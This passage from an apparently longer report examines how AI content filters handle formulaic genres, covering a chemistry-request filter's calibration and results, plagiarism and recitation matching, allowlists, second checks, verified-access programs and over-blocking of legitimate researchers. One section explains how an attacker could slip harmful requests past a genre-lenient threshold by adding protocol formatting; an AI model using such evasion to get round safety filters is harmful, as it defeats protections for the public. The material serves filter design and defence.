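The filter looks up the compound in official registers and calculates four scores. One measures how closely the compound's structure resembles that of regulated substances, and a second compares their physical and chemical properties. The other two come from models that predict its activity on 12 targets in the human body, one using a two-dimensional description of the molecule and the other using its three-dimensional shape.

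The researchers calibrated these scores on background compounds, which they split into three sets. The compounds came from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules with measured biological activity.

- They used 6,528 compounds to convert each of the four scores to p(*s*). This puts a structural similarity and a predicted activity on the same scale. The filter then adds up −log p for the four scores, so a compound that is unusual in several ways gets a high total.
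- They used another 6,401 to set the threshold on the total, so that no more than 320, or 5%, exceeded it.
- They used the remaining 6,653 to test the threshold. It flagged between 4.18% and 5.11% of them, depending on which date's list of regulated substances the filter used for comparison.

The second set is necessary because the four scores are related. A compound that looks like a controlled drug usually has similar properties too, so multiplying the four separate chances doesn't give the chance of a high total. The second set measures that chance directly.

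To check recall, Shao and colleagues tested the filter on 107 occasions when the US authorities placed a compound under control, letting it use only the substances already regulated at the time. It flagged 89 of the 107. It caught 57 of the 58 compounds with a familiar scaffold (the ring framework at a molecule's core) but only 32 of the 49 with a new one. It could not score another 25 occasions because too few substances were regulated beforehand.

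A simpler version without the two activity models caught 90 of the 107. Adding a signal also raises the scores of harmless compounds, so the threshold has to rise to stay within the false-positive budget. The extra signal therefore helps only if it raises the scores of harmful compounds more than those of harmless ones.

A small language model sorts requests by action into four classes. Descriptive requests are for information about a compound, and protective requests are for advice on handling it safely. Transformative requests are for help making or changing it, and acquisition requests are for help obtaining it. The filter allows descriptive and protective requests for any compound. It intercepts transformative and acquisition requests, labeled "operational" in the table, if the compound is flagged. If the compound is not flagged but the evidence is incomplete, the filter holds these requests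 for review.

The researchers combined 64 request templates with 82 compounds that came under control after 2016 and 410 reference compounds.

| Request | Number | Intercepted | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, controlled compound | 2,624 | 2,464 | 160 | 0 |
| Operational, reference compound | 13,120 | 544 | 2,752 | 9,824 |
| Descriptive, any compound | 7,872 | 45 | 224 | 7,603 |
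| Protective, any compound | 7,872 | 0 | 0 | 7,872 |

The filter allowed 98.3% of descriptive and protective requests, including those about controlled drugs. A filter that reacted to a compound's name would have blocked many of them.

The system stopped or held 25.1% of operational requests about reference compounds, but its scores flagged only 17 of the 410 compounds, or 4.1%, which is within the 5% budget. The other 21 percentage points came from 86 compounds whose identity or source the system could not establish. Raising the threshold would release none of these 86. They need better records or review by a chemist.

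If requests held for review count as stopped, recall is 100%, the false positive rate is 25.1% and J is 0.75. If only intercepted requests count, recall is 93.9%, the false positive rate is 4.1% and J is 0.90. The slower the reviewers are, the better the first set of figures describes a chemist's experience.

All 269 descriptive requests that the filter stopped or held came from two templates. One asked for an explanation of a form for approving sample purchases, and the filter stopped or held it for 47.4% of compounds. The other asked for edits to an existing text, and its rate was 7.3%. Both contained the vocabulary of making or buying chemicals, although the user wanted only help with paperwork. Formulaic administrative language thus caused all of these errors, and the 1.7% average hid the much higher rate on an ordinary purchase form. Shao and colleagues suggest training the classifier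 on more examples of administrative and editorial requests.

These results are weaker evidence than 31,488 requests would suggest, because they come from 64 templates whose wording the researchers had examined during development. Official registers also helped flag 59 of the 77 controlled compounds that the filter intercepted, so the historical replay is a better guide to how the filter would treat a drug that no register lists yet.

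### Removing what everyone shares

Leaving shared material out of the comparison can also improve a similarity-based filter. Programming teachers have long done this with Moss, a plagiarism checker developed in 1994. An instructor can submit a base file, such as the skeleton code for an assignment, and the program ignores any match that also appears in that file. According to *Moss: A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, this eliminates false positives from "legitimate sharing of code".

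An instructor can't foresee everything that students will have in common, so Moss also ignores any passage that occurs in too many submissions. An early version of its submission script set the default limit at ten programs. The recommended limit was three or four for short introductory exercises, where most correct answers look alike.

The operator of a recitation filter could use standard licences and common file headers as base files, and ignore passages that occur in more than a set number of repositories. In GitHub's 2021 trial, at least 35 of the 41 recitations appeared in more than a hundred files, so a limit of ten would have hidden most of the real copying along with the harmless idioms.

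Whether that is a loss depends on what was copied. Reproducing the text of the GPL harms nobody, but a function from a restrictively licensed library may also have spread to a hundred repositories. The lyrics of a hit song appear on thousands of websites, but they are still somebody's work. Counting copies can't separate popular works from conventional material unless the filter also checks whether the copies all credit one source.

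Many journals screen submissions with iThenticate, a text-matching program. According to Crossref, editors can exclude quotations, bibliographies, chosen phrases, short matches and the whole methods section. The program finds the methods section by its heading, such as "Methods" or "Materials and methods". Crossref warns that this may fail if the section is inside a table, the document has a watermark, or headings look the same as the body text.

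Excluding the methods section from comparison hides any real copying in it. COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, treats overlap in methods as less worrying because scientists commonly reproduce them, but still objects if a writer presents someone else's method as new. An author could also put copied discussion under a "Methods" heading. For a protocol, a list of standard phrases would work better, since the whole document is methods and excluding them would leave nothing to compare.

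US courts face the same task in software copyright cases, and many use a test known as abstraction-filtration-comparison. A federal appeals court set it out in 1992 in *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a dispute over part of a program for scheduling jobs on mainframe computers. The test has three steps:

1. Abstraction: describe the program at several levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose.
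2. Filtration: at each level, remove whatever copyright doesn't protect. This includes ideas, material in the public domain, and anything that efficiency or outside requirements dictated, such as compatibility with other software or standard practice in the industry.
3. Comparison: compare what remains with the other program, and ask how important any copied part is.

Filtration would remove the library calls, their order and probably the loop from code that downloads a web page and reads a list from it. Little would be left to compare, so even a long match would not show wrongful copying. Most recitation filters make the comparison without filtering out these elements first.

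The test is hard to automate because filtration requires judging why a programmer wrote something a particular way. Two experts may disagree about whether efficiency left the programmer any real choice. A filter can only approximate filtration, for example by checking how many independent programmers have written the same lines.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds every passage in a language model's answer that also occurs verbatim in the model's training data. To choose which passages to show users, it estimates how rare each one is by multiplying together the frequencies of its individual words. It keeps the passages with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer, so an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, yields 23.

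A low product usually means that a passage is long, contains rare words, or both. During development, the researchers compared this rule with keeping the longest passages. On 98 conversations, the first document shown was relevant 64.3% of the time with the frequency rule and 57.1% with the length rule. The difference was only seven conversations, and the test measured relevance to the topic, not copying. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* uses the same rule in its tracing tool to remove common phrases that match by chance.

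The rule has two weaknesses for formulaic genres. First, it treats words as independent, whereas surprisal takes the preceding words into account. "Notwithstanding" and "hereinafter" are rare in general text, so a standard clause containing them looks distinctive, even though any lawyer could complete it. Using word frequencies from contracts instead of the whole web would partly correct this. The originality report already has a genre baseline because it compares works within one genre. Second, the rule always keeps some passages. If a contract is entirely boilerplate, the tool will show the least common boilerplate, so an operator who wanted to block or warn would still need a threshold.

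### Exemptions, second checks and appeals

An allowlist is the simplest remedy for licences and public-domain texts. When the filter finds a match, it checks whether the passage also appears in a collection of texts that anyone may copy. It ignores any passage that does and applies its threshold to the rest. If Claude writes out the GPL and adds a copyright line, the filter ignores about 35,000 characters and checks only the copyright line.

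A list of permitted texts suits licences well because a few dozen fixed texts would cover most requests. Scripture is harder because the list has to show which translations are free of copyright in each country. Someone must also update the list as copyrights expire and churches revise their prayers.

A content-based filter should exempt only the quoted words and still check the rest of the message, because propaganda tweets have contained Quran verses.

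Exempting user-supplied text, such as an uploaded lease, is also suitable only for similarity-based filters. A hazard classifier must check pasted text because someone planning harm may already have most of a dangerous procedure and want help with the missing step.

A slower second check can examine what a fast filter flags. If the fast filter flags 5% of harmless contracts and the second check wrongly confirms a tenth of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.5%. However, the second check can also miss harmful texts that the first caught. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful texts that reach it, the two together catch 81%. The lower false positive rate also depends on the checks making different mistakes. A second model that reacts to the same pathogen name as the first will confirm its false alarms.

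OpenAI introduced such a check with GPT-5.6 for some requests about cybersecurity and biology. The user waits while it runs, then either gets the answer or learns that the system can't show it. A user who doesn't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model without the check.

If OpenAI's systems have recently rated many of an account's requests as potentially risky, the check may apply to every request from that account for a limited time, which new flags can extend. A virologist whose ordinary questions keep setting off the first filter could then have to wait even for help with a travel budget. The account-level check uses earlier flags as evidence, but in a formulaic genre those flags may all be false.

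Citing a source instead of blocking the output suits code, as Copilot's references showed. But Liu and colleagues warn that a document OLMoTrace matches to a model's output did not necessarily cause that output and shouldn't be treated as support for it. Citation also doesn't help with dangerous content, because the reader still receives it.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes and give the operator labelled examples for the next calibration. OpenAI asks users whose harmless requests it repeatedly blocks to send support the exact message, the time, the request number and a short description of the task. A thumbs-down on a single response helps OpenAI improve its systems but doesn't immediately lift the checks on an account. OpenAI also tells users to leave out proprietary information, so a lawyer or drug developer may be unable to show the text that caused the problem. Few people appeal,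 so the examples come mainly from persistent users.

### Verified access

If the text of a request can't reveal its purpose, the operator can vet the sender, which changes the base rate. In the earlier example, naming a dangerous pathogen raised the probability of harm to about 0.5%. If vetted researchers are a hundred times less likely to mean harm, the probability is about 0.005% when one of them uses the same words. The true figure is probably lower still, because virologists routinely name pathogens, so the name is weaker evidence of harmful intent when it comes from them. Under the cost rule, the operator can then allow requests from vetted researchers that it would block from strangers.

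Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research and development. When Anthropic announced the model in September 2026, the program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1. In a 2025 report, Anthropic said it vets users by hand before exempting them from its classifiers, checking whether their organization is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure.

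OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model, available to some customers, that is trained not to refuse sophisticated questions but still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI checks each organization's research purpose, governance and security in advance, monitors use afterwards, and can restrict or withdraw access. No classifier blocks answers in real time, so an honest scientist should see very few interruptions, but monitoring may detect misuse only after the model has answered.

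OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serves a similar purpose for security professionals doing authorized work. In workspaces that an organization manages, only approved staff can use it, not customers or other outsiders.

Verified access helps only those who can get it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers, but it is for selected institutions with service agreements. A student, a small laboratory or a scientist at a university abroad may do the same harmless work and remain blocked. These schemes also vet organizations or people rather than each request, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password gets the same access as any other approved user. They do nothing for a developer who wants a licence file or a parish that wants a prayer, and no operator should need to verify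 anyone's identity for those requests.

### Harmful content in conventional form

Any leniency towards a genre also benefits an attacker who can imitate it. In the invented example, the operator could set a threshold of 45 for everyday requests and catch almost every harmful one. But with a separate threshold of 93 for protocols, the filter would catch only 9% of the harmful requests it classified as protocols. An attacker could then get many more harmful requests past the filter by adding numbered steps and laboratory vocabulary, which is easy to do.

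Three precautions reduce this risk without giving up on calibration.

The safest approach is to relax only the similarity-based filter. If that filter skips licence text but the hazard classifier still checks the whole answer, the exemption doesn't make it easier to get help with a weapon.

An operator can also choose the threshold based on a request's source instead of its wording. A contract-review product for law firms can apply a threshold calibrated on contracts to everything its customers upload. Someone using a public chatbot can't get that threshold by starting a message with "Whereas".

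Finally, the recall test in step 6 should include harmful texts in the genre's usual form. Heimann and colleagues did this for contracts by planting manipulative instructions in real agreements. For protocols, the equivalent would be hazardous procedures in standard laboratory format. Only vetted experts should write these, and the tester would have to keep them confidential. Without such texts, the test could miss that a filter catches crude requests but not harmful texts by people who know the genre.

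### Remedies and test sets by genre

Some material for the missing test sets already exists. OpenAI uses 264 questions to measure how well its models can troubleshoot laboratory work. Of these, 108 are based on commonly published protocols from a dataset called ProtocolQA, and 156 are based on 52 protocols that scientists wrote out from their own work. Researchers could use the same questions to measure refusals. But even if a filter flagged none of them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its false positive rate at 1.1%. The real limit would be higher because the 156 questions include three on each protocol, so they aren't independent. Some questions also concern virology, so an expert would first have to decide which are harmless.

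The recommendations in the table follow from the causes of error found in each genre. *ChemGuard-MS* tested the separation of compound and action in chemistry, but no experiment has shown that the other recommendations work best.

| Genre | Likely cause of error | Best remedy | Test set needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences, contracts and court documents | Long matches with text that anyone may copy; detectors that score whole contracts as suspicious | Allowlist of licences; exemption for text the user uploaded; thresholds calibrated on full-length contracts | Complete licences of many lengths and types; recent contracts, with and without planted instructions; ordinary as well as disturbing judgments |
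| Code | Idioms that programmers write independently; defensive work that uses the same code as attacks | Discounting widely shared passages and citing the rest; verified access for security work | Solutions that programmers wrote separately to the same tasks; defensive tasks paired with harmful ones |
| Scripture and liturgy | Old texts in protected editions; devotional words that a classifier links to violence | Allowlist of public-domain editions by country; retraining on ordinary devotional use | Prayers and passages from several religions and languages, in free and protected translations; threats and propaganda that quote scripture |
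| Laboratory protocols | Standard steps that reveal little about purpose, so the name of the target decides | Judging the target and the requested action separately; verified access for dual-use research | A representative sample of protocols from many fields, including their paperwork; a confidential set of hazardous ones in the same format |
| Traditional music | Many performances of one tune; reference files that claim public-domain works | Register of public-domain tunes, so that a melody match alone triggers nothing; a baseline of human pieces in the same style | New recordings of the same tunes by different players, with related tunes labelled; real copies of protected recordings |
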